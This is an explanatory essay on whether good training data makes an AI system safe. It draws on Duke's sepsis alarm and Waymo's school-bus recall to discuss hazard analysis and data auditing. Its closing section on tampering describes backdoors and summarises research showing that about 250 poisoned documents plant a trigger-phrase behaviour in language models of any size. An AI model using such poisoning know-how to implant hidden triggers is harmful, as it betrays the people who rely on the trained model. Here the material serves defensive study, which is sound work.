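# Whether good training data makes an AI system safe in use, and what else is needed

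## What it means for an AI system to be safe in use

In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, welfare offices use it to pick claims for investigation, and driverless cars use it to recognise what is on the road. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, run chatbots as well as software agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Because the examples shape what the program later does, people who worry about such software usually look at the examples first. They ask whether the records are accurate, whether they cover the people the software will judge, and whether they carry old prejudices into new decisions.

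Whether good training data makes an AI system safe to rely on depends on what we mean by "AI system", "good data" and "safe".

### The model and the system

The *model* is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The *system* is the model together with its software, tools, permissions, operators, users and procedures. For example, a sepsis model takes a patient's blood results and returns a number, but whether a doctor comes to the patient's bed depends on the whole system.

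Recital 97 of the EU's *AI Act* similarly treats a model as an essential component of an AI system but not as a system on its own. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues propose a sharper distinction for today's neural networks. They define a model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to use them. A system adds at least an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. This definition leaves out people, which is reasonable because it is meant to help regulators tell which company owes which duty, but a definition used for safety has to include them. In *Safety III* (2026), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson counts a hospital's procedures, protocols and workflows as engineered, whether or not anyone recognises their design as engineering.

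*Training time* is when developers set the model's parameters, and *run time* is when the system handles real cases. *Release* is the decision to let a system, or a new version of it, handle real cases, after which the system is *deployed*. Sun and colleagues quote the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries whose definitions many AI laws borrow, as saying that parameters change during the build phase and usually stay fixed after deployment. So work on the training data changes the model only at training time. At run time, the model must handle whatever input it receives, such as a record with a missing blood test or, for a language model, a user's request and a web page that nobody audited.

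### One alarm, from the data set to the bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and doctors want to catch it early. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina switched on an alarm for it, called Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts in unusual detail, which makes the alarm a convenient example.

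The sepsis model was trained on a data set of 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points, according to a companion paper, *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. A group of clinicians defined what counts as sepsis in a medical record by choosing measurements, thresholds and time windows, so the "right answers" from which the model learned are partly the group's decision. The model takes in a patient's age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory values and drugs. Once an hour it estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, the risk that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours.

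That is all the model does. The rest is system.

A feed pulls new entries from the hospital's electronic records every five minutes. It carries data that nurses have verified and is not connected directly to the bedside monitors, so the alarm cannot use a reading until someone has entered it. A separate set of scripts picks out patients who already meet the criteria. A threshold determines which risk numbers trigger an alert, and the team chose it partly because up to four high-risk alerts an hour seemed right for one nurse. A web application sorts the patients into four lists and shows them on a tablet held by a nurse from the rapid response team, who has other duties throughout the hospital and hands the tablet on at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

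The nurse telephones an emergency physician about every patient who has sepsis or a high risk of it, and the physician confirms or dismisses the suspicion. If the physician confirms it, the emergency staff take blood cultures and give antibiotics, while the nurse tracks whether they complete the steps due within three and six hours. Training sessions, a list of telephone numbers, two monitoring pages and a committee that approves changes support this work. One monitoring page covers the connection to the records, and the other shows daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. During a three-month silent period before the launch, the software ran on live records but no nurse worked from it.

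Much of what makes an AI system safe in use lies outside the model. Early on, for example, the team fixed a problem that better training data could not have revealed or solved. The nurse with the tablet would call a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team changed the procedure so that the nurse with the tablet called the bedside nurse directly.

The same pattern appears outside Duke. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older and much simpler alarm with four parts, only one of which is a model: staff enter the data, a link transmits the data, a program estimates a probability, and a page and an email go to the charge nurse. Yet researchers still address unevenly who should receive the alert, what threshold should trigger it, and whether staff can cope with the number of alerts, according to the review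 *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026).

### Good data, and good for what

*Data quality* is how accurate, relevant, representative, current and traceable a data set is for a stated use. The same records can therefore be good data for one hospital ward and poor data for another. Duke's team designed its sepsis model for adults who come to the emergency department, from their first assessment until they die, go home or move to intensive care. The team did not train the model to detect sepsis in intensive care, and excluded patients who went directly to surgery.

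A system's *operating conditions* are the places, users, inputs and tasks that its makers intend it for and have tested it with. In June 2019 Duke took its sepsis alarm, Sepsis Watch, to the emergency departments of two community hospitals, where the same software had new staff and patients. Sendak and colleagues concede that their account of one site does not establish how well the alarm works in other settings.

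A *fairness measure* is a number that compares a model's decisions or errors between groups of people. For a sepsis alarm, it might compare the share of septic Black patients the model misses with the share of septic white patients it misses. Equal shares are worth having, but a model that misses half the septic patients in both groups also has equal shares.

### Harm and hazard

In Kästner's textbook chapter *Safety*, harm includes financial loss, stress, pollution and damage to society, as well as death and injury. A system that could never kill anyone may therefore still need safety work.

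A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in the world. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the broader definition customary in safety assurance, a potential source of harm, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, include any event or activity that could cause harm. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss when combined with the worst conditions outside the system. The narrow definition is more useful to anyone who has to act on it, because designers have some control over the state of their system but none over outside conditions, such as how ill the next patient is.

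For the alarm, one hazard is that a patient has sepsis and nobody who could treat it knows. This may not lead to harm, because a doctor may walk past and notice. Another hazard is that staff are treating a patient for sepsis that the patient does not have. These hazards are different from model errors. A miss by the model does no damage when the patient's physician has already ordered antibiotics. And if the model flags the right patient at the right moment but the tablet is in an empty room, the first hazard is present even though the model made no mistake.

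### Reliability and safety

Safety means not causing harm. Since nobody can guarantee zero risk, in practice it means keeping the risk of harm acceptably low, taking into account both its probability and its severity. Reliability means doing what the specification requires, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), following an international standard, defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST's AI risk framework rightly lists "safe" separately from "valid and reliable", because a system can be reliable without being safe, and vice versa.

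A system can be unsafe even when it uses a reliable part. Leveson gives an example in a column for Communications of the ACM. The software that tracked the position and motion of the Ariane 4 launcher was safe in that rocket, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

Kästner's chapter illustrates the reverse case with another of Leveson's examples, a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that lets gas out early is less reliable but safer.

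The alarm's safety also depends on how people respond to it. Its model might meet its accuracy target every week while the calls go to a telephone that nobody answers. A model that raises many false alarms might do little harm if a physician checks each one and has time to do it properly. Ensuring that physicians have enough time is difficult, which is why the Duke team cared about the number of alerts per hour.

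Engineers distinguish between verification and validation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines *verification* as showing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Reliability is a matter of verification. So, for the most part, are data audits and bias tests, since both check something against a standard written beforehand. If that standard doesn't cover the unanswered telephone, a pass gives no information about it.

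*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and others, states that safety has no single concise definition. In one sense the participants discussed, a model that gives correct predictions for the wrong reasons is itself unsafe. Leveson would object that software alone cannot hurt anyone. The two views differ little in practice, because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may well go wrong when conditions change, and whoever builds a system around it has to deal with that risk. The participants did agree that the degree of harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

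### Three claims inside one question

The question "Is good training data enough?" can be about any of three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

A system that is both safe and useful will usually need good training data, because it will usually need a decent model, and a decent model needs decent data. NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance to its risk framework, lists an inherent dependence on training data among the things that set AI apart from older software. But good data are not strictly necessary for safety alone. A hospital can make a badly trained alarm harmless by not letting anyone act on it. A better example of the same approach is a thin-walled tank made safe by a valve.

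The claim that good data are *sufficient* means that any system whose data pass inspection is safe. A single counterexample refutes it, such as a correct alert that reaches nobody. Few people defend the claim outright. A defender could reply that the data cannot have been good if the system went on to cause harm, but then "good" just means "whatever prevents harm", and no auditor could check for that before release. The claim still matters because an organisation that audits its data, runs a bias test and then switches the system on is acting as if it were true, whatever its staff would say if asked.

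The remaining claim is that improving the data is the best use of effort. This can be true even if good data are not enough to make a system safe, and it can be true for one system but not another, or for the same system only at certain times. Duke put about 8,000 staff hours into Sepsis Watch. In the four weeks before launch, nearly a dozen hours a week went into building working relations between rapid response nurses and emergency physicians, who had previously had little to do with each other. The lead statisticians also saw little of the frontline staff. An extra day of cleaning the training records would probably have helped less at that point. Two years earlier, before a model existed, it might have helped a great deal. Kästner's chapter favors hazard analysis and system design as the main focus of development, but people who work on data also have a serious case, and showing that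 good data are not enough does not settle which side is right.

Whoever decides whether to release an AI system starts by identifying the hazards, then checks the data against them, looks for failures that good data do not prevent, measures fairness and tests the system as a whole. The next steps are to limit what the system can do at run time and to arrange for monitoring and repair. The decision is based on all of these steps and is reconsidered whenever the system or its operating conditions change.

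## Naming the hazards before looking at the data

An auditor needs to know what to look for before opening a data set. Recordings from a driverless car can be accurate and cover every district of a city, but nobody can tell whether they include enough stopped school buses until someone decides that the car must never drive past one. That decision also determines which errors matter, which an average accuracy figure can't show because it gives every error the same weight. A car that mistakes an empty parked bus for one that is loading children delays its passengers by half a minute, but a car that makes the opposite mistake drives through a place where children are crossing.

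Whoever has to approve the system begins by writing down what must not happen, and under which operating conditions. Leveson's method for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or device that should have kept the system within safe limits did not. This can happen even when every part works. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, identifies control actions that would be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one.

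Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is a good example because its problems with school buses are well documented. In 2025 its cars repeatedly drove past buses in Atlanta and Austin that had stopped to let children on or off. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign, is extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

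### Losses, hazards and operating conditions

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. Here the obvious loss is a car killing or injuring a child who is getting on or off the bus. An analyst would add injuries to passengers and other road users, and delays to an ambulance or a full bus blocked by a driverless car.

Thomas uses "hazard" narrowly, to mean a state of the system itself. For the child, the hazard is a Waymo car moving past a school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo can control whether the car is moving, but not whether a child steps into the road. For the ambulance, the hazard is a Waymo car blocking a vehicle that has priority.

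The analyst then turns each hazard into a rule. The car must stay stopped while the bus shows its signals, and it must not block priority vehicles. These rules conflict if the software treats the bus as a vehicle to make way for, so anyone who writes them down together has to decide which takes precedence. More driving data can't settle that, because the choice depends on which loss is worse.

The operating conditions belong on the same page as the hazards. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, asked whether the company's approach to school buses varied with these conditions, which the industry calls the "operational design domain". Time of day is especially relevant because school buses run at known hours. A company that keeps its cars off the road during those hours removes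 most of the hazard, even if nobody yet knows why the cars pass buses.

### Who controls what

An STPA diagram shows controllers as boxes, with arrows down for commands and arrows up for feedback. As a table, the one for the school buses looks roughly like this:

| Controller | What it can do | What feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake, steer, drive on, request help | Sensor data, predictions about other road users, answers from remote assistants |
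| Remote assistant | Answer the car's question | The question, and whatever view of the street comes with it |
| Waymo's engineers and safety committees | Change the software, restrict where and when cars drive, recall | Field monitoring, traffic tickets, complaints |
| School district and its police | Issue tickets, ask for a halt | Cameras on the buses |
| NHTSA | Demand information, investigate, oversee recalls | Press reports, complaints, company filings |

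An analyst who draws the diagram has to ask whether the feedback reaches someone who can act on it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Pickford, a senior officer in the Austin school district's police, argued that Waymo knew what its cars were doing, because it paid each ticket on time. But when the district raised the matter at a meeting in November 2025, company officials at first denied that the cars endangered students. Pickford said that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

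A ticket works on a human driver because the driver is the one who pays it. A ticket to Waymo changes nothing on the road unless whoever pays it tells the people who write the software or decide where the cars may go.

### Unsafe control actions and their causes

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. Applied to the driving software and a stopped bus, this produces a short list:

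- The software does not brake for the bus.
- It drives on from a standstill elsewhere in the street, such as a side road, while the stop arm is out.
- It brakes too late to stop short of the bus.
- It stops correctly but ends the stop before the bus has finished loading.

The same questions apply to people. A human assistant can tell a car that a school bus's signals are off when they are on, and a company can keep its cars running during school-bus hours after learning that they pass the buses.

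The Austin district saw more than one of the listed hazards. Its transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. A car that stops and then leaves may have a different problem from one that never stops.

In the last step the analyst asks why a controller would act in such a way. Waymo described one such scenario in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), when it recalled the software of 3,067 cars. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend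 to do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

On this account, nothing had broken. The sensors worked, and the feature responded to the prediction as its designers intended. The prediction was wrong, but it was dangerous only because other software acted on it by driving off. Someone who tested either the prediction software or the yielding feature alone could easily have missed this danger.

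A later incident involved a human controller. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a school bus that stopped on a street in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a fifth human driver followed.

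When the NTSB published its account in March, it had not determined why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been poor. The question also combines two things, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and four passing cars may have made the signals seem to be off. Analysts using STPA would examine the procedure as well as the person, because somebody designed the system so that one mistaken word could send the car past the bus. How much protection human approval offers is a matter for the design of run-time safeguards.

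### The attempted cures

Waymo traced the behaviour fairly quickly. According to its recall report, the first known case was on 22 September 2025, when Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, on the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, halted, and then drove around the front of the bus close to children getting off. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the interaction that month, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. The correction reached the cars between 5 and 17 November.

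In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the school district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The five cases are weaker evidence against the correction than the district believed, because some cars may not yet have received it.

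The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused.

The recall of December 2025 did not change the cars either. In a software recall, the company notifies the regulator of a defect and its fix, and Waymo had already installed the fix in every car.

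By 1 December the district had recorded 20 violations. Early that month it lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours collecting data, which it later described as covering "various light patterns and conditions". On 19 December, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, a bus camera filmed a Waymo car that slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The incident with the remote assistant followed on 12 January, and another on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, and the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, as Education Week (2026) reports.

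On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. The agency says in its filing that most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation occurred after Waymo completed the correction on 17 November 2025. It also wants to find the causes of these later incidents. In late November 2026 its database still listed the query as open.

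NHTSA gave no total, but the districts' counts allow a rough estimate. Austin had recorded 14 violations by the time of Waymo's assurance on 5 November, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) lists six in Atlanta, the last on 11 November. If NHTSA counted all 20, more than 20 others must have come after the correction. Austin had reported only about five of these later incidents by mid-January, so NHTSA probably knows of many that the early press reports did not cover.

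The correction may still have helped. Most of the incidents came after it, but that period was several times longer than the autumn weeks before it, so the rate may have fallen. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, reports that Waymo told Reuters it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That can be true alongside NHTSA's statement, because a citation requires someone outside the company to notice the violation, and the first case in Waymo's chronology led to no citation. Still, the numbers make it hard to believe that the interaction Waymo found in October 2025 was the only cause.

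There were earlier signs of this. Waymo tied 12 citations to the interaction, all between 25 September and 14 November. The two districts had counted 25 violations by 20 November, so at least 13 either drew no citation or, in Waymo's view, had another explanation. The Atlanta cases also began in May, before the August release.

### Which causes more data could cure

Since both the NTSB and NHTSA left the causes open, any sorting of them is analysis and may turn out wrong.

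More data could plausibly help the cars recognise that a bus is loading. The question on 12 January suggests that the software could not tell with confidence whether the signals were on. In the Atlanta case, the car approached from the bus's right, while the stop arm was on its left. Recordings of many makes of bus, from unusual angles and in poor light, are the natural way to reduce such uncertainty, and the parking-lot session was an attempt at this. But four hours with seven buses is a small sample, and a parking lot lacks the traffic that surrounds a real stop. The violations in December and January do not prove that the session failed, because Waymo was still reviewing the results and engineers need time to turn recordings into a new release.

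For prediction, better examples of how stopped school buses behave might keep the software from computing that the car is in the way, which would make the interaction rarer. But they would not remove the rule that made the car drive on. Waymo changed that rule so that the software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus. A hazard list with both hazards on it would have shown the need to set this priority in advance.

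Extra training data for the driving software does not address the remaining causes. It does not make the assistant's question clearer, give the assistant a better view, or ensure that an engineer hears about a ticket. It also does not settle whether cars should run at school-bus hours while the cause is unknown. Waymo has made that kind of decision in another case. According to a later recall report (NHTSA, 2026), the company restricted freeway driving after incidents in construction zones until it could find and address the root causes. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June 2026, nine days after it started updating the software.

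Some data could make matters worse. Austin's school bus cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. An accurate and representative record of driving in Austin therefore contains many examples of people illegally passing school buses. Whether or not this played any part at Waymo, a team that trains a car to imitate such a record has to know about the hazard before it can decide which examples to leave out.

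### Waymo's reply

Waymo has a serious defence. None of these incidents led to a collision, and the company points out in its recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week and do better than human drivers. The incident in Austin on 12 January gives this claim some support. Five human drivers passed the bus, and only the Waymo car stopped and checked first.

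Waymo's overall safety record is also good. The company reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries in the cities where it operates. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites independent analyses that support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

But the general record covers all driving, and stops for school buses are a tiny part of that, so a car can be excellent on average and still poor at this one task. To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at it, we need the number of violations per encounter for each, and the 24 violations in Austin and the 7,000 by other drivers are only totals. The company may well be able to make the comparison, because NHTSA asked it how often each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, and its safety board looked at rates for human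 drivers before deciding on the recall. But in its press statements it asserts the result without giving the rates.

If 24 passes produce no collision, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12% of such passes end in one, which is weak reassurance when the victim would be a child. Most of the reassurance has to come from the working sensors. This is also why STPA starts from hazards, so that the analyst can act when a car passes a loading bus, without waiting for a collision.

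A human driver's bad habit stays with that driver, whereas Waymo's August release gave its whole fleet the same flaw. A good correction can remove the flaw from every car within two weeks.

### Safety in its setting, and the objections

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies Leveson's thinking to AI in general. He criticizes the first edition of the International AI Safety Report for defining the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He argues that safety depends on how all the parts of a system, including people and procedures, work together in a particular environment, so an engineer can examine the reliability of a model in isolation, but not its safety.

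Like Leveson, he distinguishes reliability from safety. For example, flying is safe even with imperfect weather forecasts because crews update them with live measurements and train for sudden changes. People should therefore work from the top down, first defining safety goals for the setting and then deriving from them what the model has to do.

The recall supports his view. The safety of the new prediction method depended on a yielding feature elsewhere in the software, so no score for the method alone could have shown whether it was safe. The case also gives some support to those who would rather improve the model. If the car had confidently recognised the bus's signals on 12 January, it would not have needed to ask for help, and the assistant could not have misled it.

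One objection to STPA is that it is slow. Waymo changes its software every few months or faster, and a full analysis of each change would need people who understand the prediction software, the remote assistance and the school-bus laws of every state. The usual answer is that losses and hazards seldom change, so the analyst need only redo the part that a new release affects. That would have helped little in August 2025, because somebody would first have had to realise that a change in how the software predicted other road users affected how the cars handled school buses.

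The result also depends on the analyst. An analyst who never thought of a blocked ambulance would have had no reason to look at the yielding feature, and one who drew the system boundary around the car would have left out the assistant in Michigan. The interaction is easy to find now that Waymo has described it, so the case cannot show that an analysis in July 2025 would have found it. Waymo may well have had a hazard analysis of some sort. No one can prove that a list of hazards is complete. Dobbe criticizes the International AI Safety Report on this point, asking what its list of risks might leave out, but the same criticism applies to the approach he supports. STPA does produce a written list that other people can check and add to, which they can't do with an assumption that was never stated.

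The objection is most serious for general-purpose models. A language model that anyone can use for anything has no single setting, so it has no fixed set of losses, operators or procedures to start from. Dobbe accepts this and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models. He calls the underlying problem "the curse of flexibility", a phrase from Leveson. No physical material limits what software can do, so its makers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what it should do, or even what it should not do.

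That advice is of limited use to an organisation that has already decided to use such a model. Analysing each deployment is more practical. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft the letters that patients take home. Without knowing how the model works inside, the hospital can name the loss (a patient takes a harmful dose), the hazard (a letter with a wrong dose has left the hospital) and an unsafe control action (a doctor signs without reading). But it cannot list the ways the model might get a dose wrong by reasoning alone. The model's developer is better placed to study those, but does not know how the ward works.

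## Checking the training data

Once the hazards are on paper, an auditor can open the data set and judge whether it is good enough for the stated use.

Standards bodies have tried to make data quality measurable. ISO/IEC 25012 (2008) lists fifteen characteristics of good data, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), its drafters did not have training data in mind. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 5259, is for machine learning. Its part on measures, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers 23 characteristics. These include accuracy, completeness and traceability, which are also in the older standard, as well as balance and representativeness, which matter especially for training.

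Most of the measures are ratios. The auditor divides the number of items that meet a requirement by the number to which it applies. If 1,000 patient records should contain a blood test and 930 do, completeness is 0.93.

Accuracy is harder to check. In *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) argue that hardly anyone uses these measures because the standards tell people to count the accurate values without explaining how to decide whether a value is accurate. Their software can learn what acceptable values look like from a clean set of reference data. In their experiments, its scores fell steadily as they added more errors, and the models' performance fell along with the scores. But an auditor without clean reference data can't train the software, and a range check will miss a wrong value that is still plausible, such as a feverish patient's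 temperature recorded as 37°C.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), which is about data for vehicles, treats the overall quality of a data set as not directly measurable. Engineers measure its characteristics one by one and interpret them for the application. The auditor therefore has several separate numbers to weigh.

### Where the records came from

The audit starts with each record's provenance: who collected it, when, with what instrument, and what anyone changed afterwards. It measures the share of records for which the auditor can trace all this. As Jung and colleagues point out, a program can count audited records only if the data set stores that information; otherwise, someone has to find it.

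Data sets often lack metadata, the description of what the data are. Nine of the practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) had worked with such data sets. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) studies people who must show that their training data meet quality and legal requirements, and its title suggests that they have to track down missing information themselves.

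Suppose a hospital buys a set of patient records with a column headed "sepsis" and doesn't know whether a doctor, a billing clerk or a script filled it in. A model trained on that column might predict which patients have sepsis, or which patients were billed for it. The hospital could quickly find out how the column was filled in from a datasheet, a document in which the makers of a data set explain how they collected it and what it is for.

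### Whether the labels are right

A label is the answer a model is supposed to learn for an example. To check labels, the auditor draws a random sample, asks experts to label it again without seeing the original labels, and counts the mistakes. If 20 labels in a sample of 400 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between 3% and 8%.

Mistakes in the test set are a particular problem because they distort the score people use to decide whether to release a model. Suppose 5% of the yes/no labels in a test set are wrong. A perfect model would disagree with all of them and score 95%. A model that scores 96% must have reproduced some of the mistakes, so it would be wrong to choose it over the perfect model.

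The distortion is much worse for rare conditions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and 5% of the labels are again flipped at random. Five patients with sepsis lose their positive label, and 495 patients without sepsis gain one. The perfect model then appears to find only 95 of the 590 positive labels, about 16%. A hospital that trusted this figure would reject the model even though it detects every case of sepsis.

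Relabelling finds random mistakes easily, but consistent ones are harder to detect. If the staff at one hospital always record sepsis a few hours late, the model learns the delay and still scores well when tested against labels with the same delay. Experts who relabel the data can also repeat the original mistake. For example, if they use the Duke clinicians' definition of sepsis, they will miss any patient with sepsis whom that definition leaves out.

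A test can also have correct labels and still be easy to game. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-option multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. They built a stricter version of 868 questions by dropping those that three other language models could guess from the options alone.

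### Whether the data cover the operating conditions

To check coverage, the auditor divides the operating conditions into situations and counts the examples of each, giving priority to situations on the hazard list. The auditor compares these counts with the population the model is meant to make inferences about, which ISO/IEC calls the target population.

Writing down the situations is the hard part. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical uses, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Six of them described a lack of requirements for data variety or of criteria for when a data set is complete. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, how much rain and how much snow. Another was told to collect data "under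 varying weather conditions" and wondered what that meant. The interviews also showed that teams sometimes based the intended operating conditions on the data they happened to have, when those conditions should determine which data they collect.

Even a large dataset can have too few examples of a rare situation to test a model on it. If something occurs once in 100,000 images, a million images contain about ten examples of it, and a test set made from a fifth of those images has about two. A model that gets this situation wrong half the time still has a one in four chance of getting both right.

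Collecting more images of the same kind is slow, because it would take a hundred million of them to get a thousand examples of a rare hazard. It is quicker to collect the missing examples deliberately, as Waymo did when it filmed school buses in a parking lot. However, stopped school buses are then far more common in the data set than on any street, so the model may detect them where there are none. The standard lists both balance and representativeness, but no single data set can have both for a rare hazard. One solution is to keep two test sets, one that reflects ordinary use and one that consists of the dangerous situations.

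The auditor should also count examples for each group of people the system will judge. Some developers give more weight to records from certain groups, which is a choice about fairness as well as coverage.

### Age, duplicates and leakage

Jung and colleagues describe currentness as the degree to which data are of the right age. An expert sets a limit, such as two years, and the auditor calculates the share of records within it. The right limit depends on how fast conditions change. Pictures of dogs stay useful for decades, but sepsis records may mislead a model within a week if the hospital changes its laboratory equipment. A model trained on stale data typically does well on old cases and worse on each successive month of new ones, so the auditor can check for this by testing separately on the most recent records.

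Timeliness is how soon data become available after the event they describe. Duke's alarm, for example, receives a reading only after a nurse has verified it. If a team trains such a model on old records and uses the time each measurement was taken instead of the time it entered the system, the model is trained on information it will not yet have at the bedside.

Duplicates are records of the same thing. A program can easily find exact copies, but near copies take more effort. The measure of duplication is the share of records that occur only once. Eight interviewees in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* had dealt with duplicates. Duplicates give some cases too much weight and make coverage look better than it is. At ten frames a second, a million images is about 28 hours of film, and ten examples of a rare situation could all come from one second of film of the same bus.

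Duplicates also cause leakage, where information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose a model gets 80% of new cases right, but a fifth of the test cases are copies of training cases that it has memorised. It will score 84% on the test. ISO/IEC recommends looking for overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to cope with new data, by comparing the errors on training data with those on separate test data. With leakage, the test data are no longer separate, so the gap between the two error rates shrinks and an auditor is less likely to notice overfitting.

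The team splits the data by patient, street or date instead of by record, so that two hospital stays of one person never end up in both the training and test sets. The auditor checks for overlap between the sets, then reads through the inputs for any that give away the answer. For example, a sepsis model that takes a patient's drugs as input might learn that patients on certain antibiotics have sepsis. This is true, but the antibiotics only show that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so an alarm based on them is of little use.

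### Tampering

Faults in training data can also be deliberate. An attacker who can slip records into the data may try to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until an input contains a certain phrase and then do what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they don't contain the phrase.

Developers can compute a file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one recorded at collection. This protects data in storage but does not detect a web page that was already malicious when the developer downloaded it.

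A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a behaviour in a language model that learns from billions of words of public text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished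 model.

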